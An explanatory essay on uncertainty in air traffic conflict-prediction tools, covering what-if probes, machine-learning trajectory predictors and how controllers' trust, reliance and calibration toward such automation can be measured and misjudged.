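The aircraft start 56.6 miles apart. If A's pilot begins the same 15-degree turn a minute late, they are only 45.3 miles apart by then, and the closest distance falls to 5.9 miles. After a delay of about 97 seconds, a 15-degree turn is no longer enough. (The calculation treats the turn as instantaneous.)

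Suppose the errors in the predicted distance follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5 miles. The predicted 7.4 miles is 2.4 miles, or 1.6 standard deviations, above the minimum, so the chance that the actual distance falls below the minimum is about 6%. If the standard deviation is three miles, the same margin is only 0.8 standard deviations, and the chance rises to about 21%.

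| Clearance for A | Predicted closest distance (miles) | Chance of less than 5 miles, error of 1.5 miles | Chance of less than 5 miles, error of 3 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Right 10 degrees | 4.9 | 52% | 51% |
| Right 15 degrees | 7.4 | 6% | 21% |
| Right 15 degrees, a minute late | 5.9 | 27% | 38% |
| Right 20 degrees | 9.8 | under 0.1% | 5% |

A probe that reports only the predicted distance would show 7.4 miles and no conflict in both columns, although the risk is more than three times as high with the less accurate predictor. With that predictor, the controller would need a 20-degree turn to reduce the risk to about what a 15-degree turn achieves with the better one.

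In the top row, where nobody turns A, the less accurate predictor gives a 90% probability of conflict instead of 99.9% for the same traffic. A low probability can mean that the aircraft are likely to pass far apart, or that the software cannot predict their positions accurately.

Designers have to choose a threshold probability that triggers a warning. With a 10% threshold, the 15-degree turn would pass with the better predictor and fail with the worse one, while with a 5% threshold it would fail with both. The method in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) uses such a threshold for aircraft in cruise. It estimates the uncertainty from an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts of the same weather. One simple way to use an ensemble is to predict both aircraft's paths under each wind forecast and count how often they come too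 close.

### A third aircraft

A third aircraft, C, starts at (50, −53) and also flies north at 480 knots at the same level. It stays about 16 miles from B. On its original course, A would pass about two miles from C, so the controller has two conflicts to solve. Turning A right by 15 degrees solves both, because A then passes 7.4 miles behind B and, a little over a minute later, 7.4 miles behind C.

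With the 1.5-mile error, each pair has a 6% chance of ending up less than five miles apart. These risks aren't independent, because aircraft A is in both pairs. If its pilot turns a minute late, both distances shrink to 5.9 miles.

How much this matters depends on where the errors come from. Suppose errors in A's predicted path account for half of the variance in each distance, and independent errors in B's or C's path account for the other half. The errors in the two distances then have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that A comes too close to at least one of the other aircraft is about 10%, close to the 11% expected if the two risks were independent. But the chance that it comes too close to both is 1.4% instead of 0.3%. If A comes too close to B, the chance that it also comes too close to C is about 25%, so the controller may face a second problem while still dealing with the first.

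The geometry can also reverse the correlation. If A passed between two aircraft, an error that took it closer to one would take it further from the other. The total chance of a problem would be about the same, but two problems at once would be very unlikely.

Errors can also cancel within a single pair. When A and B both hold fixed headings, an unforecast wind that is the same for both pushes them equally and does not affect the distance between them. Software that draws a separate random wind for each aircraft would overstate the uncertainty in that distance. An ensemble avoids this if each run uses the same wind forecast for every aircraft.

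### What will happen and what would happen

A what-if probe answers a different question from an ordinary forecast. An ordinary forecast covers everything likely to happen next, including whatever the controller is likely to do. A probe has to predict the result of one particular clearance, whether or not a controller would normally give it. In the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, the difference is:

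forecast: P(path | track so far)

what-if probe: P(path | track so far, do(clearance))

The "do" marks something that a person sets deliberately, as opposed to something that tends to accompany the track in past data.

A hypothetical record of past climbs shows why it matters to test a climb against the surrounding traffic. In this record, the pilots of 100 aircraft wanted to climb from FL 300 to FL 380 on a route where other aircraft often cross at FL 340. Sixty of the 100 had crossing traffic. Controllers stopped 57 of those at FL 330 until the other aircraft had passed, and let three unusually fast climbers go straight up. The other 40 had no crossing traffic and climbed without stopping.

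Suppose a model is trained on the tracks alone, without the clearances, and 57% of the aircraft in them levelled off at FL 330. If it reports only the most likely path, it will predict that the next aircraft levels off there too. A controller might use this model to test an uninterrupted climb to FL 380 while another aircraft is approaching at FL 340. The display would show no conflict, because the predicted path stops 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. The prediction is quite good as a forecast of what controllers usually bring about, but the aircraft will stop at FL 330 only if the controller tells it to, and a controller who believes the display has no reason to do so.

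Giving the model the positions of nearby aircraft as well can make the problem worse, because it can learn that climbing aircraft levelled off in 57 of the 60 cases with crossing traffic (95%). It will then predict a level-off most confidently in the cases where an uninterrupted climb is dangerous. The model's forecasts can therefore become more accurate while the model becomes less useful for testing whether a hypothetical climb is safe.

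Giving the model the clearances as well lets it learn separately from aircraft cleared to FL 330 and aircraft cleared to FL 380. This removes most of the error, but controllers do not issue clearances at random. In the earlier example, the controller asked the pilot of IVB995 whether the aircraft could keep up its rate of climb before clearing it past the crossing traffic. If the pilot had said no, the controller would have waited, and that climb would not be in the data. The three aircraft that climbed through FL 340 in the invented record were there because they were fast. A model that learns from them may predict that a heavy, slow aircraft would also get above the crossing traffic in time. Aircraft do not fly the clearances that controllers reject, so the record has few examples that would correct the model.

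A physical model such as BADA is less prone to this problem. It takes the end of the climb from the clearance and calculates the rate from an equation, regardless of the controller's reasons. Project Bluebird's predictor keeps the equation but derives its corrections from past flights, which still reflect controllers' choices. Leaving out constrained flights, as the descent study did, helps with interrupted descents but may also remove many of the flights from the busiest traffic, where controllers need the tool most.

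Pepper and colleagues say that controllers and AI agents could use the Bluebird predictor's most likely path in place of BADA. Their test used clearances that controllers had actually given, so it is a fair test for the current plan. But controllers also use what-if probes to check options that they then reject. The test didn't include those options, and the errors could be larger for them.

### How newer models learn what an aircraft will do

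Some recent models receive the clearances, while others have to infer the aircraft's intentions. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (Henderson, De Ath and Pepper, 2026) describes software that receives the clearances and picks out pairs of aircraft that a controller would need to watch or separate. Supervisors could use the number of pairs to forecast workload. The software covers a sector above London's airports where most of the traffic is climbing or descending.

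The software uses each aircraft's last clearance to predict its path for the next 12 minutes. Controllers in this sector often give aircraft shortcuts, so the software also predicts a second path for the aircraft under examination, straight to the last point on its route through the sector. It flags another aircraft if either path brings the two within 15 miles and their possible heights are close enough. The second prediction is much like a what-if probe that runs automatically.

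An earlier version of the method, from another research group, compared the whole range of levels between each aircraft's present height and its exit level. In this sector those ranges overlap so often that the check ruled out very few pairs. Henderson and colleagues replaced each range with a cone of likely heights from Bluebird's probabilistic predictor. The cones can show when two aircraft on crossing tracks may be far apart in height as they pass, even though their ranges overlap.

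Two licensed controllers helped adapt the method. Its F1 score rose from 0.69 to 0.84 on 50 new traffic pictures that controllers had labelled. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of flagged aircraft that were relevant with the share of relevant aircraft that the software flagged. The researchers made several changes at once, so the improvement cannot be credited to the clearances alone. The controllers labelled the aircraft they thought deserved attention, a looser standard than whether an aircraft would have come within five miles.

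At the other extreme, the model in *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) works from tracks alone, without a flight plan, chart or clearance. It is a neural network trained on 12 days of low-altitude traffic around San Francisco. It uses about two minutes of one aircraft's positions and velocities to generate roughly the next two.

A network that gives a single answer and minimises its squared error will drift towards the average of the possible futures. If half the aircraft turn left and half go straight on, the average is a shallow turn that nobody flies. FlowATC avoids this with a technique called flow matching. In training, the program blends random noise with a real future path, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the path:

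blend = (1 − t) × noise + t × real path, with t between 0 and 1

direction to learn = real path − noise

To make a forecast, the program starts with fresh noise and adjusts it in 20 small steps, using the network's output at each step. Different noise produces different forecasts, so the aircraft may turn left in one sample and fly straight on in the next.

The samples are well calibrated for traffic under normal control. At 28 places where traffic divides, the largest version of the network predicted that 32.2% of aircraft would go straight on, and 32.9% did. Its 80% intervals for the change of heading contained the true value 81% of the time, and its 95% intervals 92% of the time. But the network learned how often aircraft flew each manoeuvre, including those that controllers ordered, and it has no input for testing a different order. Petit and colleagues found that errors in height over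 two minutes depend mainly on whether the aircraft levels off, climbs or descends, which is often the controller's decision in controlled airspace. They propose using the samples to estimate conflict risk and suggest adding controllers' radio messages in future.

The FlowATC results also show how much an accuracy claim depends on the measure. Assuming that each aircraft continued in a straight line at constant speed gave an average error of 3,480 metres at the end of the forecast. A single sample from the smallest network was off by 3,148 metres, an improvement of about 10%. The best of 20 samples was off by 686 metres, about a fifth of the straight-line error, but nobody can tell which sample is best until the aircraft has flown. A network with 14 times as many parameters reduced the single-sample error to 2,157 metres.

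The company Metron says that AirCue, its deep-learning model for predicting changes in speed, altitude and direction, is four times more accurate at three minutes ahead in the airspace around New York's airports, according to Military Aerospace's *Brightline and Metron to integrate AI-based air traffic prediction technology*. Metron does not say there how it measured the error or which system it compared AirCue with. It says conventional predictors assume that aircraft will stay on their current flight paths. That is roughly true of a short-term conflict alert, but iFACTS already uses flight plans and clearances, so being more accurate than a straight-line prediction would not show that AirCue is better than the tools en route controllers have.

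Controllers often delay one aircraft to make room for the one ahead, so neighbouring aircraft can also help predict what a controller will do. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and Lee, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts landing times at Incheon International Airport in South Korea. The network takes two minutes of tracks from all the arriving aircraft within 70 miles and learns how much weight to give each one when predicting another's landing time. It was more accurate than linear regression and two methods based on decision trees.

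Including the controllers' likely actions makes sense when an airport is planning its gates, but in a what-if probe it would bring back the problem of the 95% level-off. The Incheon network also gives each aircraft a separate average and standard deviation and treats the remaining errors as independent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that modelling the links between these errors could capture the uncertainty better, but would take considerably more computing. A conflict probe with this design would underestimate the chance that one late turn by A would bring it too close to both B and C.

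Radio messages are a more direct source because they state what someone intends to do. Vinodh Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, tested predictions that use these messages at a small American airport with no control tower, where pilots announce their plans to one another. Speech recognition turns each call into text, and a large language model reduces the text to a label, such as taking off or joining a particular leg of the circuit around the runway. Another network combines the label with the aircraft's track to predict 15 weighted possibilities for where the aircraft will be. The predictions had smaller errors than methods that used only past movement.

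The method handles one aircraft at a time because it assumes that what pilots say already takes the others into account. Calls at such airports are also loosely worded. Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues point out that other researchers have built predictors around controllers' instructions, which translate more easily into speeds, altitudes and points on a route. In an en route centre, speech recognition could keep the software's record of clearances up to date when a controller is steering aircraft around storms and has no time to type. A controller who wants to test a clearance before speaking to the pilot would still have to enter it.

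## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

A controller who tests a climb with a what-if probe and sees no conflict can give the clearance at once, work out the crossing in her head first, or ignore the display. Her trust in the probe affects that choice, but so do her workload, the rules and her confidence in her own estimate, so an observer cannot tell from her actions alone how much she trusts the probe.

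### Attitudes and actions

The usual definitions come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applies research on trust between people to machines. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, here a tool, will help them achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is needed only when both conditions hold, so a controller doesn't need to trust a conflict probe about two aircraft that are plainly flying away from each other.

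Lee and See treat trust as an attitude within a sequence they take from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A controller might believe that the probe predicts nine climbs in ten correctly. That estimate is the probe's perceived reliability. Her trust is how willing the estimate makes her to depend on the probe when separating two aircraft. Another controller could make the same estimate and trust the probe less, because a one-in-ten chance of error alarms him more. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, what a person does with the output, such as accepting, checking or ignoring it.

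Reliability and trustworthiness are properties of the tool and don't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Reliability is the share of its predictions or advice that is correct for a specified type of case. Trustworthiness is how capable the tool actually is of helping with the task, which depends on more than reliability. For example, two conflict detectors might both be right 95% of the time, but they are not equally trustworthy if one makes only false alerts and the other misses head-on conflicts.

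Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) developed a trust questionnaire for EUROCONTROL, which they describe in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (ATM stands for air traffic management). Controllers who tried the questionnaire said they could still trust a tool that missed complicated conflicts, but not one that missed a single simple head-on conflict. Two former controllers added that a hidden fault is more dangerous than an obvious breakdown, which controllers can work around.

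Some researchers instead define trust as an intention. Lee and See quote a popular definition from management research, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, and the EUROCONTROL guidelines define trust as willingness to act on a tool's output. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse trust with everything else that affects what people do. Under them, a controller who becomes willing to act on an alert only because she is overloaded would count as trusting it more.

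### Where trust and reliance part

A controller might believe that his conflict detection tool is wrong about one in three descending aircraft. On a quiet morning, he works out each descent himself. In the afternoon, with 18 aircraft to look after and several pilots calling at once, he acts on an alert without checking it. His opinion of the tool hasn't changed, but he no longer has time to work out the descent himself.

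*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a difficult task can lower people's trust in a tool while increasing their reliance on it. Trust falls because the tool makes more errors, and reliance rises because people find the task harder too. Sometimes people even defer to the tool when they would have judged better alone.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 active-duty US military aviators do four computer tasks at once, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was higher. Their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, and the task was not air traffic control, but the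 result fits the case of the overloaded controller well.

A colleague of that controller might trust the same tool completely and still check every alert against the radar because her centre's procedures require it. Someone who saw only what the two controllers did that afternoon would think she trusted the tool less.

People may also not use a tool for reasons unrelated to trust. In a EUROCONTROL simulation in December 2000, Goillau and colleagues questioned 20 Scandinavian and German controllers who had a rule-based medium-term conflict detection tool. Some did not use it because they doubted its reliability, and others because they found it of no practical help.

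### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust means trusting a tool more than its capabilities justify, and undertrust means trusting it less than they justify. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but that word suggests a low level of trust, which is appropriate for an unreliable tool. A controller can also trust a tool highly and still undertrust it, for example by expecting 90% of its predictions to be right when 98% are.

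Lee and See link overtrust to misuse, which is relying on a tool where it isn't good enough, and undertrust to disuse, which is rejecting a tool that would help. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In a control room, the two errors are not equally serious even when they are the same size, because overtrust may lead to a loss of separation, while undertrust usually wastes time, fuel or attention.

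Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a tool and how reliable the tool is in the case at hand. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution means that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust. Specificity means that trust should depend on the particular function in use and the current conditions. For example, a controller may have good reason to trust a tool's predictions for level flight but not for climbs, and to trust both less on a day when the wind forecast is poor.

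### Calibrated forecasts and calibrated trust

Forecast calibration concerns the tool alone, while trust calibration also involves a person's expectations:

forecast calibration: probability the tool states = frequency of the event

trust calibration: reliability the person expects = reliability of the tool, in this kind of case

The second line uses perceived reliability in place of trust because it is a percentage and can be compared directly with the tool's record.

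A forecast can be well calibrated even if a controller's trust in it is not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a conflict probe displays a 20% chance of a loss of separation for each of 100 trial clearances, and tests show that 20 of them would have led to one. The forecast is well calibrated. But a controller who once had a bad experience with the probe may treat each 20% as if it meant 60%, and refuse clearances that she would accept if she believed the display.

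Suppose another tool displays "95% certain" beside every descent forecast, but only 70% of those forecasts are right. The forecasts are badly calibrated. A controller with long experience of the tool may have learned to ignore the label and expect about seven in ten to be right, in which case his trust is well calibrated. If the supplier then corrected the labels without telling him, he would go on discounting figures that were now accurate.

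Tests of software can therefore establish only forecast calibration. For example, Pepper and Thomas's test of their climb intervals could not show whether a controller would believe those intervals.

### Right on average and wrong in both phases

A controller's expectation of how often a tool is right may match the tool's overall record exactly and still be far off for particular phases of flight. In an invented example, a tool predicts whether each of 500 flights in cruise and 200 in descent will conflict with another flight. The controller expects it to be right 90% of the time in both phases.

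| Phase | Correct predictions | Reliability | Controller expects | Error in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 490 of 500 | 98% | 90% | 8 points too low |
| Descent | 140 of 200 | 70% | 90% | 20 points too high |
| All flights | 630 of 700 | 90% | 90% | none |

The controller's trust is 8 points too low for the 500 flights in cruise and 20 points too high for the 200 in descent, so the errors cancel exactly. Her calibration is perfect on average but poor case by case. She makes needless checks in cruise, and in descent she expects the tool to be wrong one time in ten when it is wrong three times in ten.

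Average calibration also depends on the mix of traffic. If the controller moves to a sector with 200 flights in cruise and 500 in descent, the same tool will be right in 546 of 700 cases, or 78%. Her expectation of 90% is now wrong overall as well, although neither she nor the software has changed. A second controller who expected 92% in cruise and 88% in descent would be right that the tool does better in cruise, but his resolution would be poor because he would expect a gap of 4 points when the actual gap is 28.

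Accuracy on the descents can also differ between alerts and non-alerts. Suppose that 30 of the 200 flights were heading for a conflict, and that the tool gave an alert for 80 flights, 25 of them correctly, and no alert for the other 120, of which 115 were safe. The tool would still be correct for 140 flights, or 70%. But an alert would be right only 31% of the time and the absence of an alert 96% of the time, so a controller who expected 70% from both would still be badly calibrated.

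This division could continue by aircraft type, airline and weather, but not down to the single flight, where the prediction is simply right or wrong. A sensible limit is what the controller can know when she has to decide. Her trust can reflect that an aircraft is a descending turboprop, because she can see that, but it can't be expected to reflect a weight that only the airline knows.

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested something close to the cruise and descent example. Air traffic controllers looked for conflicts in a real-time simulation, using a tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when some aircraft left their flight plans. Masalonis told one group about this difference beforehand, and that group trusted the tool less when aircraft left their plans. A short briefing can evidently make trust more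 specific, but it did not improve overall performance. The briefed controllers caught more real conflicts but also reported more false ones.

### Asking controllers

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. A widely used one, by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury (2000), asks people how far they agree with favourable and suspicious statements about a system. In *Adapting a Human – Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment*, Mercer, Hunt and Martin (2014) reworded it for controllers and tried it in two NASA simulations in 2013, keeping seven of its twelve items in the first and eight in the second. Retired controllers rated items with key words such as "reliable", "wary" and "harmful" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very").

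*The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) describes the first simulation in detail. The controllers had to deliver arrivals for Atlanta to a fixed point on time, using a tool that predicted each aircraft's delay and suggested a speed. The researchers fed the tool six combinations of errors in wind and aircraft performance. After each 55-minute run, the controllers filled in the trust scale. Its items agreed closely with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this agreement) of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. This doesn't show that the scale measures trust, because questions about how much people like a tool could agree just as closely.

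The scale cannot show whether trust is calibrated case by case. Mercer and colleagues designed it to measure an underlying attitude to the automation, without reacting strongly to the automation's current accuracy. A controller who trusted the tool equally with good and bad wind data would look desirably steady on such a scale, even though calibrated trust should fall when the data are bad. Trust scores and reliability are also measured in different units. A rating of 6 out of 7 does not mean that someone expects 86% of predictions to be right, so a questionnaire alone cannot identify overtrust.

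Controllers in the EUROCONTROL simulations complained that a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them. Of those who answered, 78% agreed that they either trusted a tool or did not, and 78% agreed that they could rate their confidence in degrees. Goillau and colleagues took this as a direct contradiction of earlier research, but the two can be reconciled. The controllers said they would use a trusted tool only if their confidence in it for the specific situation was high enough, and applying a threshold to graded confidence gives a yes-or-no answer. Their "confidence" is close to perceived reliability, and their "trust" is close to a decision that the tool is fit for use.

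A little over half of the controllers said they would need a minimum level of reliability before using automation, and they put it at 99.95% to 100%. Yet *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a companion volume reviewing the literature, reports that controllers had by then come to rely on short-term conflict alert despite its known reliability problems. People's general statements about how much reliability they require are evidently a poor guide to what they will accept in practice.

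A more direct method is to ask controllers, before each outcome is known, how likely the tool's next prediction is to be right. Researchers can then compare the answers with the results, separately for each kind of case. One way to score the answers is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the cruise and descent example, answering 90% every time scores 0.090. Answering 98% in cruise and 70% in descent scores 0.074, which is better because lower scores mean more accurate answers. Average calibration does not capture this difference between the two sets of answers.

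Such estimates require many cases, since a tool that is right about 70% of descents could by chance get 11 or 17 of the next 20 right. Someone also has to establish whether each prediction was right, which is difficult if the controller has turned the aircraft in the meantime. Asking the controller interrupts her work and may prompt her to scrutinise a forecast she would otherwise have accepted. Her answer also gives only her belief, leaving out how she feels about the risk and what she will do.

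### Watching what controllers do

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of what people mean by trust. Researchers often divide them by whether the tool has given an alert. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, uses "compliance" for agreeing with an alert and "reliance" for accepting that all is well when there is no alert. "Dependence" covers both, and corresponds to reliance in Lee and See's broader sense. The division is useful because false alerts mainly reduce compliance, while missed conflicts mainly reduce reliance in Patton's sense.

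An acceptance rate does not show whether people accept the right advice. Suppose one controller accepts 95% of a tool's 200 descent predictions without regard to their quality. He accepts 133 of the 140 correct predictions and rejects only 3 of the 60 incorrect ones, so he is right in 136 cases, or 68%. The tool alone would have been right in 70%. A second controller accepts only 72% of the predictions, but her reliance is much better because she accepts 126 of the correct ones and rejects 42 of the incorrect ones. She is right in 168 cases, or 84%.

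Researchers measure acceptance of correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI, finds that researchers still confuse measures of reliance with measures of appropriate reliance.

The paired rates also have limits. A controller who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer alone, so an experimenter needs to record the controller's own judgement before she sees the advice. Rejecting incorrect advice takes skill as well as suspicion, because she must be able to tell which predictions are wrong. If she can't, accepting a cruise prediction that is 98% likely to be right is a good decision, so the ten failures in 500 shouldn't be scored as overreliance.

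Hunt measured reliance as a matter of degree, using the difference between the speed the tool suggested and the speed the controller then gave the pilot. In two of the six error conditions, the size of this difference was related to the delay the tool predicted, while the trust ratings, which were favourable, shifted clearly in only one of them. Hunt concludes that trust and reliance are related but distinct. The evidence is weak because it comes from three controllers who were told to use the automation until they no longer could. A fourth stopped asking for speed suggestions after the second run, complaining that the tool was "jumping all over the place". This was the clearest case of rejection in the study, but Hunt had to leave out that controller's data.

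Response time is another possible measure of trust. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such measures, a fast response to an alert implies that the person trusts it, and a slow one implies that they want to evaluate it first. In air traffic control, a controller could equally respond fast because they had spotted the conflict before the alert.

Checking is perhaps the most natural sign of doubt. Researchers can count how often a controller measures a distance on the screen or asks a pilot to confirm a climb rate, and eye trackers can record how long she looks at the tool. To interpret the count, they need to know how much checking the situation deserves. If a check always catches an error, it is worth making when:

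(1 − reliability) × cost of an error > cost of a check

When predictions are 98% reliable, checking them is worthwhile if an error is more than 50 times as bad as the effort of a check. When they are 70% reliable, it is worthwhile if an error is more than 3.3 times as bad. A loss of separation is far worse than 50 glances at a screen, so a controller with time to spare should check at both levels of reliability, and her checking is weak evidence of which predictions she trusts more.

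Kelly and colleagues describe a related dispute over "complacency", or checking too little. Some researchers had inferred complacency from missed faults. The psychologist Neville Moray replied that even someone who checks at the ideal rate will miss some faults, and that it is rational to check a machine less often if it rarely fails. A missed fault alone therefore doesn't prove overtrust. Kelly and colleagues add that with real aircraft, people want more checking than the ideal rate, though nobody has worked out how much more.

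### Whether trust is the wrong target

Researchers should arguably set trust aside and aim for appropriate reliance, since only actions keep aircraft apart. Considerable evidence supports this view. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. When experimenters raised a tool's reliability, ratings of trust rose twice as fast as dependence did, so a developer who reported only the ratings would overstate how much behaviour had changed.

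Masalonis similarly found that controllers' trust was related to unquestioning acceptance of the tool's judgements only in the group that had not been briefed. The briefed controllers trusted the tool less in the difficult traffic, yet they said they were generally more likely to accept its judgements without question, which was mostly the right thing to do.

The objection is a good reason not to substitute trust scores for observing behaviour, but it does not show that trust has no influence. Trust and reliance can correlate weakly across people because they use rating scales differently or have different workloads, even if each person relies on a tool more when their own trust in it rises. Trust may also affect reliance in combination with other attitudes. In Patton's laboratory experiments, which used a warehouse task and a task of identifying hostile ships, people used automation more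 when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Kelly and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with simulated industrial plants, operators' trust and self-confidence together predicted well when they would take over from the automation.

Researchers can also observe appropriate reliance only in the situations they test. A controller who checks every alert because the rules require it will rely on the tool appropriately in a trial, whether or not she overtrusts it. Her trust starts to affect what she does when the centre relaxes the rule, or when she has time to check only some of the alerts and must choose which.

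A centre also can't choose a remedy from reliance data alone. Suppose it discovers that its controllers ignore 40% of correct alerts. If they underrate the tool, showing them its record might help. If they are too busy to respond, they need earlier alerts or fewer aircraft. They may also have solved most of those conflicts before the alerts appeared, so nothing needs fixing. To find out which explanation is right, the centre would have to ask the controllers what they thought of the tool.

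## Which prediction errors a controller gets to see

Controllers judge a tool partly by how its past predictions turned out. But their job is to intervene in the traffic it predicts, so many predictions are never tested, and others turn out wrong without anyone noticing.

### Prevented conflicts and unflown options

If a tool predicts that aircraft A and B will pass two miles apart in eight minutes, the controller may turn A so that they pass ten miles apart. She has prevented a loss of separation if the prediction was right and sent A on a needless detour if it was wrong, but in both cases her radar screen shows two aircraft passing safely. She can still learn a little from B, which flew on undisturbed. If B reaches the crossing point two minutes later than predicted, the alert was probably wrong, but she would have to remember the predicted time and think to check it.

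Researchers with complete radar recordings have the same difficulty. In *Tactical Conflict Detection in Terminal Airspace*, Tang, Robinson and Denery ran rule-based conflict alerts on three half-hour recordings of traffic around Dallas/Fort Worth from 2008 and 2009. They could establish objectively whether a loss of separation followed an alert, but when none did, they had to judge subjectively whether someone had prevented it. They counted such an alert as valid if a controller or pilot intervened after it, for example with a turn outside standard procedures or a marked change in climb rate.

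In one case, a departing aircraft was level at 10,000 feet while another was climbing nearby. After the alert, the controller cleared the level aircraft to climb to 21,000 feet, and the two stayed more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Tang and colleagues counted the alert as valid. But a departing aircraft eventually needs clearance to climb, so the controller may have been giving a routine instruction rather than responding to a conflict. The study's best algorithm produced 11 valid alerts and three false ones in the 90 minutes, or two false alerts an hour. If five of the 11 valid alerts were followed only by routine instructions, the false alert rate would be more than five an hour.

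The evidence is much clearer when the controller leaves a predicted conflict alone. If the aircraft then pass ten miles apart, the alert was false. Controllers often leave last-minute warnings alone. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which used data from en route, approach and tower facilities, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. But the alerts they leave alone are mostly ones they already doubt, and they step in if the aircraft start to get too close.

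When a controller accepts a what-if option and the pilot flies it, she can compare the result with the forecast. If the probe predicted a closest distance of 7.4 miles and the aircraft pass six miles apart, she can see the error. However, she normally accepts an option only if the probe shows no conflict and she sees none herself, so she learns little about the probe's alerts. She also keeps watching the aircraft and turns one of them if a climb is slower than predicted. She may then remember the episode as an extra instruction rather than as a failed prediction.

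Controllers get the least evidence about predictions for options they reject. Suppose the probe shows a conflict for a climb to FL 380, and the controller keeps the aircraft at FL 330 for another ten minutes. If the climb would have been safe, the flight burns extra fuel and nothing on the screen shows the mistake. The controller can see whether the crossing aircraft arrived when predicted, but not how fast the aircraft at FL 330 would have climbed. Similarly, if she rejects a climb that the probe showed as clear, she never finds out whether her doubts were justified.

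### Rare conflicts make alerts look bad

Even a controller who somehow saw every outcome could easily misjudge a tool, because true conflicts are rare. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the pairs a tool checks would come too close if nobody acted. The tool catches 95% of these conflicts and gives a false alert for 5% of the safe pairs. In 10,000 pairs there are 200 conflicts, and the tool catches 190 of them. It also gives 490 false alerts among the 9,800 safe pairs. Only 190 of its 680 alerts are true, or 28%:

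share of alerts that are true = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.28

The tool shows the other 9,320 pairs as clear and is wrong about 10 of them, or 1 in 932. A controller would therefore find that most alerts are false and that "clear" is almost always right. Both impressions are accurate, but they depend on the traffic as well as the tool.

| Conflicts caught | Safe pairs with false alerts | Pairs in conflict | Alerts that are true | "Clear" answers that are wrong |
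|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1 in 50 | 28% | 1 in 932 |
| 70% | 5% | 1 in 50 | 22% | 1 in 156 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 50 | 67% | 1 in 4,852 |
| 95% | 5% | 1 in 10 | 68% | 1 in 172 |

The tool in the second row misses six times as many conflicts as the tool in the first, yet its alerts are true almost as often and more than 99% of its "clear" answers are right. A controller using it would have a 28% chance of getting 200 "clear" answers without an error. About two-thirds of the alerts are true in each of the bottom two rows, in one case because the tool is better and in the other because conflicts are more common. A controller who moves to a busier sector could easily think the software had improved.

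Designers usually accept many false alerts because a missed conflict is more harmful. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite earlier work in which well over half of the alerts from some air traffic conflict detection systems could be false. They add that a longer look-ahead time makes aircraft's future positions less certain, which worsens the problem.

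Actual false-alert rates vary widely. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% were false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in upper airspace in West Africa and classified all but two as false. A controller from one of these places would therefore have good reason not to rely on the impression of a colleague from the other.

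A controller's own choices further bias the outcomes she sees. Suppose that 28 of 100 alerts are true, and that she acts on 25 of these and on 32 of the 72 false ones. Only the 43 alerts she leaves alone have clear outcomes, and 40 of them prove false. Judging by those 43, she would estimate that 93% of alerts are false, when the actual figure is 72%. Her estimate would be even higher if she were better at recognising real conflicts.

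The controller's skill has the opposite effect on "clear" answers. If she recognises and rejects half of the wrong ones, about one in 1,900 of the options she accepts will be wrong, instead of one in 932. Some of the reliability she sees in the probe then comes from her own screening.

### Small, late and noisy errors

Most prediction errors do not cause a false alert or a missed conflict. If a tool predicts that two aircraft will pass 20 miles apart and they pass 16 miles apart, nobody needs to act or is likely to notice. Such an error changes whether the tool predicts a conflict only when aircraft are due to pass close together. A controller who judges the tool by its conflict predictions could therefore see no errors for weeks in light traffic and then several in a busy hour, even though the tool was equally inaccurate throughout.

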